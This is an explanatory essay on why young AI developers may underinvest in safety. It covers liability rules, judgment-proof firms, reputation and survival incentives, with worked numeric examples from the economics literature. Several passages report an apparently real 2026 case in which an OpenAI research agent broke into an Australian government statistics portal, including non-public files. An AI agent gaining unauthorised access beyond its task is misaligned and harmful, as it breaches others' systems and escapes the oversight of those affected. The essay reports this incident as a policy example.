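# Why younger AI firms may underinvest in safety, and which liability rules could correct it

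## How liability is meant to make firms careful

Liability law, or tort law in English-speaking countries, determines when someone who is harmed can make whoever caused the harm pay. The payment compensates the victim and gives people and companies a reason to prevent harm. A line of scholars beginning with the American lawyer Guido Calabresi in the 1960s has studied liability mainly for this preventive effect. The companies that build the most capable AI models are subject to liability law like other businesses. Several are only a few years old, and a common worry is that a young company will spend too little on safety because it has little to lose. Whether that worry is right depends on how liability affects a firm's decisions and which features of a young firm would change that effect.

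### Harm as a cost of doing business

An externality is an effect of one party's activity on other people that the party has no reason of its own to consider. A factory that pollutes a river saves the price of a filter, and the people downstream bear the loss. An AI developer that skips a month of testing releases its product a month sooner, and if the product then damages other people's computers, the loss falls on them. This can happen without malice, because the developer leaves that loss out when it decides how much to test.

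Damages put the item back. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, works through a small example in which an accident would cost its victims 100. The firm that might cause it can choose among three levels of care. (A firm's level of care is how much it spends or gives up to make an accident less likely or less severe.)

| Level of care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost to everyone |
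|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Expected harm is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would cause. A firm that owes nothing for accidents considers only the cost of care, so it takes none. A firm that must pay for every accident bears the full costs in the last column, so it chooses moderate care without an official telling it which precautions to take.

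Let x be the money spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that pays h after each accident has its own interest in minimizing the same sum. Most of the ways liability can fail as a safety measure make the firm's sum differ from society's.

### Strict liability and negligence

Courts use two main rules. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it must pay only if it took less care than the law requires, a standard lawyers call due care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula, under which a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the loss times the size of the loss. In the table, moving from no care to moderate care costs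 3 and saves 5, so a court applying Hand's formula would require moderate care. Moving from moderate to high care costs another 3 and saves only 2, so the court would not require high care.

A firm under the negligence rule can then spend 3 and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15, so it will spend the 3. In theory, negligence produces the same care as strict liability.

In practice, a court applying strict liability needs only to measure the harm, but to find negligence it must also work out which precautions the firm could have taken, what they would have cost and how much good they would have done. Shavell thinks this is especially hard for research and design decisions. A firm may pass up a chance to reduce a risk if it expects that no court will ever learn of the chance, and even starting to look into it could create evidence that it existed. Much AI safety work is like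 this. For example, a developer that never tests a model for a dangerous ability leaves no test result for a victim's lawyer to find. The same uncertainty can also make firms too cautious, because a firm that cannot tell what a court will later consider adequate may try to protect itself from blame by spending more than the risk warrants.

The rules also differ in their effect on the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity a firm does rather than how carefully it does it. For an AI developer, this might be the number of models it trains or the number of agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) it runs at any time. In another of Shavell's examples, a product costs 10 to make and sometimes injures strangers. Care adds 2 to the cost of each unit and cuts the expected harm from 9 to 3. Under negligence, the firm takes care, owes nothing and, if competition holds prices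 down to costs, charges 12. Under strict liability, it takes the same care but has to charge 15, because the price must also cover the remaining 3 of expected harm. A customer who values the product at 13 will buy it under negligence but not under strict liability. It is better that this customer does not buy, because each unit costs society 15.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) proves that, if courts make no mistakes, strict liability corrects both how careful a firm is and how much of the risky activity it does when only the firm can affect the risk, while negligence corrects only how careful it is. This difference matters most for things that stay dangerous even when handled carefully. It is one argument for the strict liability that courts apply to explosives, and the reason the choice of rule could matter for AI.

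### Customers and strangers

Economists distinguish product accidents, which hurt the firm's own customers, from third-party accidents, which hurt people who have no dealings with the firm.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives an AI example of a product accident in which a company uses another firm's AI coding agent, and the agent introduces a bug into a core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns. There has been a real, though mild, case of a third-party accident. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research team set an agent to look into public spending on medicine in June 2026. After trying several techniques to get the information, the agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal, including files that were not public. By late September, investigators had found no evidence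 that it had reached personal information. The Australian government had not commissioned the research and could not supervise the agent.

The distinction matters because customers can punish a careless firm without going to court. In the earlier example, the product costs 10 to make, or 12 with care. Without liability, customers who would suffer the harm themselves, and who know the risks, will count the careless firm's product as costing 19 (10 plus 9 of expected harm) and the careful firm's as costing 15 (12 plus 3), so they buy from the careful firm. If strangers suffer the harm, customers compare 10 with 12 and buy from the careless firm. Liability is one of the few things that can reverse that choice.

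That argument requires customers to be well informed. Shavell shows in the 2005 survey that if customers know the average risk across an industry but cannot tell which firms' products are safer, no firm can charge more for being careful, and without liability none will take care. Business customers who buy often and in quantity tend to be better informed than households, but even they may be unable to judge how often a new AI model will go wrong. Liability is therefore still needed for product accidents, though it is needed more for accidents that harm third parties. Trout reaches the same ranking after reviewing the theoretical literature.

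A single accident can harm both a firm's customers and third parties. The bug in Trout's example hurts the company that chose the coding agent and everyone who relied on that company's platform, most of whom will never have dealt with the agent's maker.

### When the money runs out

Everything so far assumes that the firm can pay, but limited liability and bankruptcy cap what it pays. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. In bankruptcy, when the claims against a company exceed its assets, the claimants share what there is and the rest goes unpaid. Beyond that point, a worse accident costs the company and its owners nothing more.

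Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages a court could award for harm it caused. Such a firm takes the wrong level of care because it cannot lose more than it has. If the firm in the first table could never lose more than 50, for example, no care would cost it 7.5 on average and moderate care 8, so it would choose no care. Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. A start-up with ten million dollars is judgment-proof against an accident that does fifty million dollars of damage, and a company a thousand times richer is judgment-proof against a large enough catastrophe. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that the prospect of damages therefore cannot give an AI company a financial reason to guard against harms that exceed everything it has.

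Firms can also avoid paying for harm for reasons unrelated to their wealth. To claim compensation, a victim must discover the injury and trace it to somebody. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if an AI system helps a thief steal a bank password, the account holder may never learn that AI was involved. In the Australian case, OpenAI said it found the breach in August while reviewing its own models' misbehaviour, and it told the government by email on 10 September. A rich, well-known company that expects its accidents to stay hidden leaves some of the harm out of its calculations, as a poor one does.

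### What "young" stands for

Young AI firms may take less care than established ones, for four reasons. A new firm has few assets, so bankruptcy limits what an accident can cost it. It has had little time to earn trust, so it has little reputational capital, which is the future profit a firm expects from being trusted and would lose if that trust went. It may well fail within a few years whatever it does, and an owner who doubts it will last five years gives little weight to an accident that might happen then. It is also behind its rivals, so a month's delay for testing seems to hurt it more than it would hurt a leader.

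Each link is plausible, though some could run backwards, since a newcomer with no name may be the firm that most needs to prove itself. None of the links is about age as such. "Young" is shorthand for five things: a short history, few assets, little reputation, a high risk of failure and a low rank in the race to build better models. In a typical start-up they arrive together. Among AI developers they often do not:

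- Anthropic dates from 2021 and is not poor. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its funds on hand at $131 billion, against commitments to buy computing power of roughly $800 billion.
- xAI dates from 2023, but it has a rich owner: SpaceX, which bought it according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, had a valuation of $1.77 trillion when it went public in June 2026.
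- OpenAI dates from 2015 and so has the longest record of the three, which now includes the Australian breach. Time gives a firm a reputation, but not necessarily a good one.
- Google dates from 1998, and much of the trust it could lose through an AI accident comes from search, email and other products that have little to do with its rank in AI.
- Meta, which began as Facebook in 2004, could fall well behind in AI and still live off advertising.

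The headline figures in the first two cases may not reflect what victims could collect. With Anthropic, that depends on what assets it still has when they sue and who else has a claim on them by then. If xAI remains a legally separate company, SpaceX is its shareholder. Limited liability normally protects shareholders, even giant corporations, from a company's debts, so a developer with a wealthy parent can still be judgment-proof.

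The five causes also need different remedies. If firms underinvest in safety because they have few assets, a rule that makes them hold more capital or buy insurance could help, and it would work just as well on an older firm with few assets. If the cause is pressure to catch up, a well-funded firm that is behind its rivals might meet the capital requirement immediately without changing how it tests its models.

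### How much care is too little

A firm underinvests in safety when spending another dollar on care would reduce expected harm by more than a dollar, counting harm to the firm, its customers and everyone else. It overinvests when its last dollar of care reduces expected harm by less than a dollar, because that money would do more good elsewhere. In the first table, moderate care is the right level. High care would prevent more accidents, but a firm that chose it would be overinvesting.

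The amount a company spends on safety does not by itself show whether it is spending too much or too little. A developer whose model only transcribes speech may need few precautions, while one whose agents act on the open internet may need many, so the same sum could be too much for the first and too little for the second. The share of the budget that goes to safety is no better a guide, because it falls whenever computing costs rise, even if the precautions stay the same. Some of the most expensive precautions, such as losing sales by holding back a finished model for two months, never appear in a safety budget.

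Competition may not always reduce care. Trout reports models in which firms with very similar products compete for customers on safety and provide more of it than is efficient. That result concerns product accidents, where customers have a reason to care about safety, so it gives little reason to expect the same care for people who aren't customers.

Nobody can yet draw the curve p(x) for a frontier AI model, so nobody can tell from a company's accounts whether it is underinvesting in safety. A company's response to a change in its share of the loss is more informative. If it takes more care once it has to pay for harm it previously didn't have to pay for, and the extra care costs less than the harm it prevents, the company was underinvesting before.

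## Theory: why a firm with few assets takes too little care

Economists' analysis of how a lack of assets changes a firm's spending on care starts from a model used in both *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (Summers 1983) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986). Summers assumed that firms cannot buy liability insurance and are risk-neutral, meaning that they consider only their average costs. Shavell added insurance and separated the decision to take up a dangerous activity from the decision of how much care to take. The examples below leave out insurance and assume strict liability unless they mention negligence.

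### Where the firm stops spending

As before, the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Now let y be the firm's assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, writes the firm's own expected cost as

x + p(x) · min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. If the firm has at least h, its sum is the same as society's. If it has less, it treats every accident as costing only y.

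Society should spend on care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This happens when −p′(x)h = 1, where −p′(x) is how much a little more care lowers the chance of an accident. A firm whose assets y are less than the harm h can lose only y, so it stops when −p′(x)y = 1. Because each extra dollar of care reduces the risk by less than the one before, the firm stops too soon. At that point −p′(x) = 1/y, so one more dollar of care would prevent h/y dollars of expected harm.

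Suppose an activity could cause an accident that does $10 billion of damage, so h = 10,000 in millions of dollars. Without any care, the chance of the accident is 1%. Spending x million dollars on care lowers it to p(x) = 0.01/(1 + x), so the first $1 million halves the risk and a total of $9 million cuts it to a tenth of its original level.

| Firm's assets | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Firm's own total cost | Total cost to everyone |
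|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.5% | 50 | 3 | 51 |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0.2% | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| 10,000 or more | 9 | 0.1% | 10 | 19 | 19 |

The firm with assets of 400 spends 1 on care and has a 0.5% chance of losing everything, an average loss of 2, for a total cost of 3. If it spent 9, as a firm able to pay for the full harm would, its total cost would be 9.4. Being less careful saves it 6.4 but raises the expected harm from 10 to 50. Its h/y is 25, so one more dollar spent on care would prevent $25 of harm. A firm with assets of 100 or less spends nothing, because even its first dollar of care would save it no more than a dollar.

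### Too many firms in the activity

Shavell's other result is about whether a firm takes up the activity at all. A firm will start a project if its gain exceeds its own expected cost, so the firm with 400 will start any project worth more than 3. But the project, run the way this firm would run it, costs society, including the firm, a total of 51. Society therefore loses if the project is worth less than 51.

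If a project is worth 30, a firm with assets of 10,000 creates value by undertaking it, because the gain exceeds the full cost of 19. If the firm with assets of 400 undertakes it, the project causes a net loss of 21, though the firm itself gains 27. That firm would still go ahead if the project were worth only 10, while the richer firm would not. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage, because its expected penalty is too small to deter it.

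The two effects compound each other, because the poorest firms need the smallest gain to make entry worthwhile and also take the least care once they enter.

### When a negligence rule helps

Suppose a court instead applies a negligence rule that requires a firm to spend 9 on care. A firm that does so owes nothing after an accident. Under strict liability, a firm with assets of 3,600 would spend only 5 on care and expect to pay another 6 in damages, for a total of 11. Under negligence, it can reduce that total to 9 by meeting the standard, so it spends the 9.

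In this example, every firm with assets of more than 2,500 will meet the standard of care, although 2,500 is only a quarter of the harm. Shavell's explanation is that negligence gives firms a sharper incentive, because taking due care frees them from liability altogether, while under strict liability it only makes them less likely to have to pay.

The rule doesn't change what the firm with 400 does. Carelessness costs it 3 and compliance costs it 9, so it goes on spending 1, and it still enters for any gain above 3. A court could get this firm to take more care by lowering the standard. If the standard were just below 3, complying would be cheaper for the firm, and the expected harm would fall from 50 to about 25. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, credit Ganuza and Gomez with the general result that the best standard for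 a judgment-proof firm may be lower than for a solvent one. To apply this result, judges would have to know what each defendant was worth before the accident and openly allow poor companies to be less careful than rich ones.

Even for richer firms, the advantage of a negligence rule depends on which accidents a careless firm has to pay for. The calculation above assumes that it pays for all of them, but it may avoid liability by showing in court that the accident would have happened even with due care. If the firm with assets of 3,600 spends 5, its chance of an accident is about 0.17%, compared with 0.1% under due care, so six in ten of its accidents would have happened anyway. If it never pays for those, carelessness costs it 7.4 instead of 11. Complying would cost 9, so the firm goes back to spending 5.

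Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, prove that in this model negligence then produces the same care as strict liability. When spending on care reduces the money available to compensate victims, negligence can produce less care than strict liability. A firm would often struggle to prove that an accident was unavoidable, so the benefit of negligence is probably between zero and what Shavell calculated.

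### Care paid for with the victims' money

In the analysis so far, spending on care doesn't reduce the firm's assets. That is realistic for a driver paying attention, which takes effort rather than money, but not for a company that buys safety equipment or pays for a month of testing. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard, 1990) modeled care and damages as paid from the same funds, and found that a firm that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little.

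In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain that if a firm spends a dollar on care and then has an accident that bankrupts it, its victims collect one dollar less. The firm would have lost that dollar anyway, so the expected cost to the firm of a dollar of care is only 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident when the firm spends x on care. The victims bear the rest. A firm with assets y therefore minimizes x + p(x)(y − x), and the discount encourages it to spend more on care.

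In Miceli and Segerson's version, the poorest firms still take too little care. Care rises with a firm's assets, exceeds the best level when the firm is nearly rich enough to pay for the accident, and drops back to that level once the firm is rich enough to prefer paying in full.

The size of the effect depends on how common accidents are. Suppose the chance of an accident without care is 50% instead of 1%, and the harm is 200 instead of 10,000. Expected harm is the same as before at every level of care, so the best amount to spend on care is still 9. A firm with assets of 209 would spend about 9.25, slightly too much, while a firm with assets of 8 would spend about 1.1, far too little.

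In the original example, where the accident is rarer and larger, no firm overspends by more than about $5,000 on top of $9 million. The firm with $400 million in assets adds only about $2,500 to its $1 million of care. At a 0.1% risk, victims bear a tenth of a cent of each dollar spent on care, and so small a discount barely changes what the firm spends. Shavell makes the general point in his 2005 paper, and Trout concludes that Beard's effect would not offset judgment-proofness where the risk is a rare catastrophe.

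Legal costs also affect how much care a firm takes. Miceli and Segerson assume that a firm pays its own lawyers before its victims, and that victims sue only if they expect to recover more than the suit costs them. A firm whose assets would not cover both sides' legal costs then takes no care, because nobody will sue it. A somewhat richer firm may spend heavily on real precautions, partly so that its remaining assets are not worth suing for.

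### Preventing accidents and limiting the damage

For all the firms above, taking care makes an accident less likely. Other precautions make an accident less harmful. In Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest's examples, radar lowers the chance of an accident at sea, and lifeboats lower the harm. An AI developer might train an agent not to break into other people's computers, and also run a monitor that shuts the agent down soon after a break-in.

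The distinction matters because a firm that an accident would bankrupt either way gains nothing by making the accident smaller. Suppose the chance of an accident is fixed at 1% and care reduces the harm, from 10,000 with no care to 10,000/(1 + x). The best spending is again 9, which reduces the harm to 1,000. The firm with assets of 400 loses all of them whether the harm is 1,000 or 10,000, so it spends nothing, compared with 1 when care could prevent accidents.

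A firm with 1,800 also spends nothing, although it could pay for the 1,000 of damage an accident would do if it took proper care. If it takes no care, it has a 1% chance of losing its 1,800, which costs 18 on average. Proper care costs 9 and leaves a 1% chance of paying 1,000, for an average total of 19. The firm chooses to be judgment-proof because that is cheaper. At 1,900 the two costs are equal, and any richer firm spends the full 9.

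So firms start to limit damage at a lower level of wealth than they need to take full preventive care (1,900 compared with 10,000 in these examples), but below 1,900 they don't limit it at all. Beard's discount does not help here. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest prove that it can never lead a firm to spend too much on precautions that only reduce the size of the harm.

Most companies can take precautions both to prevent accidents and to limit the damage, and a firm may then do too much of one and none of the other. Suppose an accident would do 12,500 of harm, and spending z on limiting the damage reduces this to 12,500/(1 + z), while spending on prevention works as in the original example. The total cost to everyone is lowest, at 13, when the firm spends 4 on each. An accident would then do 2,500 of harm, which a firm with assets of 3,600 could pay. But this firm can reduce its own cost from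 13 to 11 by spending 5 on prevention and nothing on limiting the damage, which raises the total cost to almost 26.

Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest treat this as a second reason for excessive precaution in the 2006 version of their article. It does not depend on accidents being common, so it still applies to rare disasters, where Beard's effect disappears. The firm in the example would have slightly fewer accidents than if it took the right precautions, but each would do five times as much damage. A good accident record would therefore be weak evidence that such a firm was careful enough. A much poorer firm, with assets of 400, would spend too little on both kinds of precaution, again putting 1 into prevention and nothing into limiting the damage.

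Many precautions make an accident both less likely and less severe, as when a driver slows down. A firm with few assets usually takes too little care of this kind. It can take too much only if spending another dollar on care would reduce the harm by less than it reduces the assets the firm has left to pay damages.

### Which firms are judgment-proof

In the model, y is what the firm owns today. Shavell (2005) mentions that the model could also count the gain from an activity if it is money the firm will still have when an accident happens, since victims can collect that too. If the firm with 400 makes 500 from its project before an accident, it has 900 at stake and will spend 2 on care instead of 1.

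The model omits the profits that a firm hopes to make in later years, which its owners would lose in a bankruptcy and which may be worth far more than a start-up's bank balance. It also omits rivals and takes assets as given, while Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a company can keep few assets on purpose or put them where victims cannot easily reach them. Shavell's 2005 version describes individuals, and he expects many of its conclusions, but not all, to hold for firms.

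The formula also doesn't include the firm's age, so two firms with 400 take the same care however long each has been trading. A rich firm can be just as careless if its responsibility for accidents usually stays hidden. Suppose a firm has 10,000 but victims can prove its responsibility in only one accident out of 25. It expects to pay an average of 400 per accident, and where care only prevents accidents, it will spend 1 on care, as the firm with 400 does. More capital would not make it take more care, because it could already pay every claim proved against it.

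Even a rich firm is judgment-proof if the harm is large enough (Shavell's examples in 1986 included oil spills and releases of radioactive material), but a richer firm still takes more care. Suppose the possible harm is $1 trillion and care works as in the original example. The best amount to spend on care is now $99 million. A company with assets of $250 billion would spend $49 million, at which point another dollar would prevent $4 of harm. A start-up with $400 million would still spend $1 million, at which point another dollar would prevent $2,500 of harm.

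## Theory: how reputation disciplines young and established firms

The judgment-proof model includes only what a court can take from a firm. A firm that customers trust can also lose their business, even if no one sues and the firm has little money. Economists have worked out when that prospect is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality, including safety. They disagree about whether it affects new or established firms more.

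### Trust as a stake

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagine a market in which no court enforces promises about quality. Buyers cannot judge a product until they have used it, but they tell one another what they find, so a firm can pass off poor goods as good ones only once. Even so, every firm will cheat if competition has pushed prices down to costs. At that price a returning customer brings no profit, so the firm loses nothing when its customers leave. Firms stay honest only if the price exceeds the cost of producing good quality, a premium that Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money".

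A simple version of their condition compares the value of being trusted with the gain from cheating. Let π be the extra profit a firm earns each year because customers trust it, and s the one-off saving from cheating. Let r be the discount rate, which is the yearly percentage by which the firm marks down future money, and d the chance each year that it will go out of business anyway. The firm stays honest if

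π/(r + d) ≥ s.

The left side is the firm's reputational capital. Suppose an AI developer with a 10% discount rate earns an extra $5 million a year because business customers trust its testing, and could save $30 million by quietly skipping most of the tests on its next model. If it is sure to survive, that trust is worth $50 million, so it runs the tests. If it has a 20% chance of failing each year, the trust is worth only $16.7 million, so it skips most of them. Skipping becomes more profitable than testing once the yearly chance of failure passes about 6.7%, or one in fifteen.

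This seems to count against young firms, which often have a high risk of failure. But young firms may also expect to grow, and Klein and Leffler point out that a growing firm needs less extra profit today to stay honest, because it has more to lose later. If the extra profit grows at a rate g, trust is worth π/(r + d − g). With growth of 15% a year, the developer with the 20% risk of failure has $33.3 million at stake, so it runs the tests after all.

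A firm can also put money at stake deliberately. High profits attract competitors, but if a firm cut its price to win customers, they would suspect that it meant to cheat. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete instead by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising or an expensive sign. This spending works like collateral on a loan. Production equipment can also serve as collateral if the firm could not resell it. By this logic, the money a developer has spent on training a model is partly collateral, because few buyers would want a model that customers distrust, whereas computing power rented by the month is not collateral.

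### The price of a good name

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, treats a firm's extra profit as the return on an investment it makes when it is new and buyers still assume its product is made carelessly. The earlier product costs 10 to make carelessly and 12 to make with care, so a careful newcomer has to sell its first unit for 10, at a loss of 2. Once buyers know the firm takes care, they pay 12.2. If the discount rate is 10% between one sale and the next, the extra 0.2 on every later sale is worth 2 at the time of the first sale, which exactly offsets the loss.

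In general, the price is p = c + r(c − c₀), where c is the cost of the careful product, c₀ is the cost of the careless one, and r is the interest rate. This price is just high enough to keep an established firm honest, since cheating would save it c − c₀ once but lose it future profits worth the same amount. In this model a firm's age doesn't affect its incentive to be careful, though a newcomer needs enough money to get through the first sale.

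Safety is harder to sell than most kinds of quality. In a 1980 draft, Shapiro considers features that buyers may not notice even after using a product, and gives safety features as an example. If buyers have only a probability q of learning the product's true quality each period, r in the formula becomes r/q. If q is 1/20, the price has to be 16 instead of 12.2.

In this example, a well-informed customer would pay at most 16 for the careful product, because at that price both products cost the customer 19 once expected harm is included. If carelessness were any harder to detect, customers would do better to buy the careless product, and a reputation for safety would be worth nothing.

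### Whether a longer record makes a firm more careful

Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, finds that a firm can gain more from good conduct as its record lengthens. In his model of lending, some borrowers have only safe projects, some have only risky projects that lose money on average, and others choose between the two each year. Lenders see whether a borrower repays but not how it used the money.

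At first, lenders cannot tell safe borrowers from risky ones, so they charge everyone a high interest rate to cover likely defaults. High rates leave a borrower little future profit to protect. A borrower that can choose between a safe project and a risky one will choose the risky one, since it keeps the gains if the project succeeds and the lender goes unpaid if it fails.

Over time, the borrowers who fail drop out. Suppose 40 of 100 new borrowers have only risky projects, which fail one year in five, and the other 60 never fail. After five years, about 13 of the 40 still have a clean record, so the share of bad risks among borrowers with clean records has fallen from 40% to 18%. Lenders can then charge those borrowers less. This makes a clean record worth protecting, so borrowers who can choose between risky and safe projects switch to safe ones.

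Diamond expects the same pattern in markets for goods whose quality buyers cannot see. Reputation never makes firms careful if careful conduct earns too little even for a trusted firm. The pattern also depends on how many bad newcomers there are, and if there are few, reputation makes new firms careful at once. An AI company founded by researchers whom customers already trust might therefore have good reason to be careful from its first day.

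Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about age, using a model of managers' careers. A manager's results each year depend on talent, effort and luck. Nobody knows the manager's talent at the start, and employers pay what they expect the manager to produce, so a good year raises later pay. If what employers know at the outset is as informative as one year's results, the first year's results make up half of their updated estimate of the manager's talent, while the tenth year's make up only one eleventh. Managers therefore work hardest at the start of their careers, when effort has the largest effect on later pay.

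Employers expect newcomers to work hard and allow for this when judging their talent. But a newcomer who relaxed would look less talented, so newcomers keep working, in what Holmstrom compares to a rat race. Effort would eventually fall to zero if talent never changed, but it settles above zero if talent keeps changing, because employers keep watching. Heinsalu (2018) corrects errors in the mathematics in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* and finds the results qualitatively unchanged.

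The model is about people, so applying it to firms takes some care. A developer that releases a new AI system every few months keeps giving customers something new to learn about the developer, so even an old one might keep making an effort.

The two theories disagree partly because they assume different things about what outsiders can see. Holmstrom's employers see better results, on average, when a manager works harder. Diamond's lenders receive the same repayment from a careful borrower as from a lucky gambler. The everyday reliability of a chatbot is closer to Holmstrom's case, because users see the results constantly, while the risk of a rare disaster is closer to Diamond's. Suppose careful firms have a 0.1% chance of a disaster each year and careless firms 1%, and a customer thinks a new firm is equally likely to be either. After ten years without a disaster, the customer should still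 be only about 52% sure that the firm is careful. Even an old firm can hardly earn trust just by avoiding disasters, so it needs other evidence, such as outside inspections, to convince customers that it guards against them.

In *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022) model how a firm's investment in quality depends on the time since its last public success, rather than on its age. Buyers learn about quality from occasional breakthroughs. When none comes, the firm's reputation and revenue fall, and it eventually closes. The firm invests little just after a breakthrough, when buyers are so confident in its quality that they would attribute a period without breakthroughs to bad luck. It invests more as its reputation falls, then stops when it is close to closing.

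A 2013 draft by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn shows that a firm close to failing keeps investing in quality only if it knows its own quality. A firm that is unsure stops investing, since it will probably close before any improvement shows. A firm that knows its quality continues, because it would see an improvement at once and stay open. Continued investment would not necessarily make a struggling AI developer safer, though. If its customers mostly notice new abilities, it may spend its last money on those rather than on safety.

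Diamond's problem begins with the quality of the entrants, which a government can influence. In *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns*, Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordonez (2015) model firms that decide once, when they enter a market, whether to pay for high quality. Some entrants pay because buyers learn which firms did. Without that learning, no firm would pay and the market would shut down. When firms sell at the current market price, a tax on entry always strengthens the incentive to pay for quality and makes society better off, even after counting its effects on prices and output. With fewer entrants, prices are higher, and higher prices are worth most to firms that earn buyers' trust and last. The result may not carry over fully to AI developers, which decide how much to test every time they build a model.

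### One accident, many losers

The discussion so far has assumed that each firm has its own reputation. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, one firm's poor quality reduces future sales for every firm in the industry. Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), which Trout cites, analyses groups whose members' own records are only partly visible. Outsiders judge each member partly by the group's past conduct, so newcomers can suffer for the actions of members who left long before.

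A shared reputation gives each firm a reason to free-ride, or leave others to pay for something that benefits everyone. Suppose five developers each have $50 million of trust at stake, and a serious accident at any one of them would destroy all $250 million. One developer could spend $2 million to reduce the chance of such an accident by two percentage points. The precaution would save the five firms $5 million on average, but only $1 million of that would go to the developer that paid for it, which is less than the precaution cost.

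The incentive is weakest for a firm with little reputation of its own. If the fifth developer is a newcomer whose reputation is worth only $5 million, the same precaution is worth $100,000 to it and $4 million to its four rivals.

Trout expects frontier AI developers to face this problem if a severe accident turns the public against the whole industry. No AI accident that severe has happened yet, so Trout uses nuclear power as an example. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American plant owners realized that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and sends operators report cards, and it once brought down a plant owner's chief executive by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers the institute unusually effective, though it relies partly on the regulator's power to revoke licences.

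The same accident gave the industry a reason to hide its failings. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the company that had built the reactor, the case began to expose poor practices at both firms. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. A shared reputation can therefore lead firms to suppress bad news about one another as well as to improve safety. Trout thinks the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, is very far from matching the nuclear institute.

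### What customers can see and whom they protect

Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), argue that market forces can partly or fully substitute for product liability. A firm whose product injures its customers will lose sales, so for widely sold products the threat of lawsuits may add little to the firm's incentive to be careful, and lawsuits are expensive. Trout cites their article for evidence that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety.

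The argument is strongest where customers soon learn about the danger. Trout thinks customers can judge much of the everyday reliability of consumer AI products, because reviewers document faults and public tests measure how often models make things up. They have more trouble seeing how a company uses their data or noticing that a chatbot is slowly reinforcing a user's delusions.

A developer that avoids tests for fear of creating evidence also leaves its customers less informed. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) warns that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage disclosure, although society depends heavily on developers to find new risks. A liability rule meant to reinforce reputational pressure could therefore weaken it. Ramakrishnan proposes that government bodies or neutral experts check that developers investigate properly.

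Competition can also weaken reputation. Trout reports that Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, find that reputation does less to keep products safe as rivals become more numerous or their products more alike. The condition for honesty helps explain why. If competition cuts the developer's extra profit from $5 million to $2 million a year, its reputation is worth only $20 million even if it is certain to survive, so it will skip tests that cost $30 million. A firm that loses customers may also save less by skimping on each unit it sells, but an AI developer still saves about as much by skipping tests, because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it. The models in which firms with similar products provide too much safety avoid this problem because they assume that customers can see how safe a product is before they buy it.

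Reputation protects people who are not customers only to the extent that customers react to harm done to others. A company that reads about an AI agent breaking into a government website may wonder what the agent would do on the company's own network, and some customers may leave because they are disgusted. But customers respond mainly to what they learn from an accident about their own risks, so the business a firm loses may not be proportional to the harm.

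Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage to strangers, no court would make the developer pay, and the developer would lose all its reputational capital. If care works as in the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, reputational capital takes the place of assets in the developer's calculation. A developer with $50 million of it to lose would spend nothing on care. One with $2.5 billion to lose would spend $4 million, less than half the right amount. Neither would spend more if the damage to strangers were ten times as large but customers reacted the same way.

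## Theory: survival and the race to catch up

A firm that loses trust may earn less in the future, and if it goes bankrupt, its owners lose all of its future profits. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric added those profits to the judgment-proof model in a 2017 article that Trout explains. A firm's survival motive is the wish to keep it in business for its future profits, beyond the assets it has now.

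### What owners lose when a firm fails

A firm in Evans and Gilpatric's model can fail because it owes more in damages than it can pay, or because it earns too little to keep going. Spending on care makes a ruinous damages award less likely but makes the firm more likely to run out of cash.

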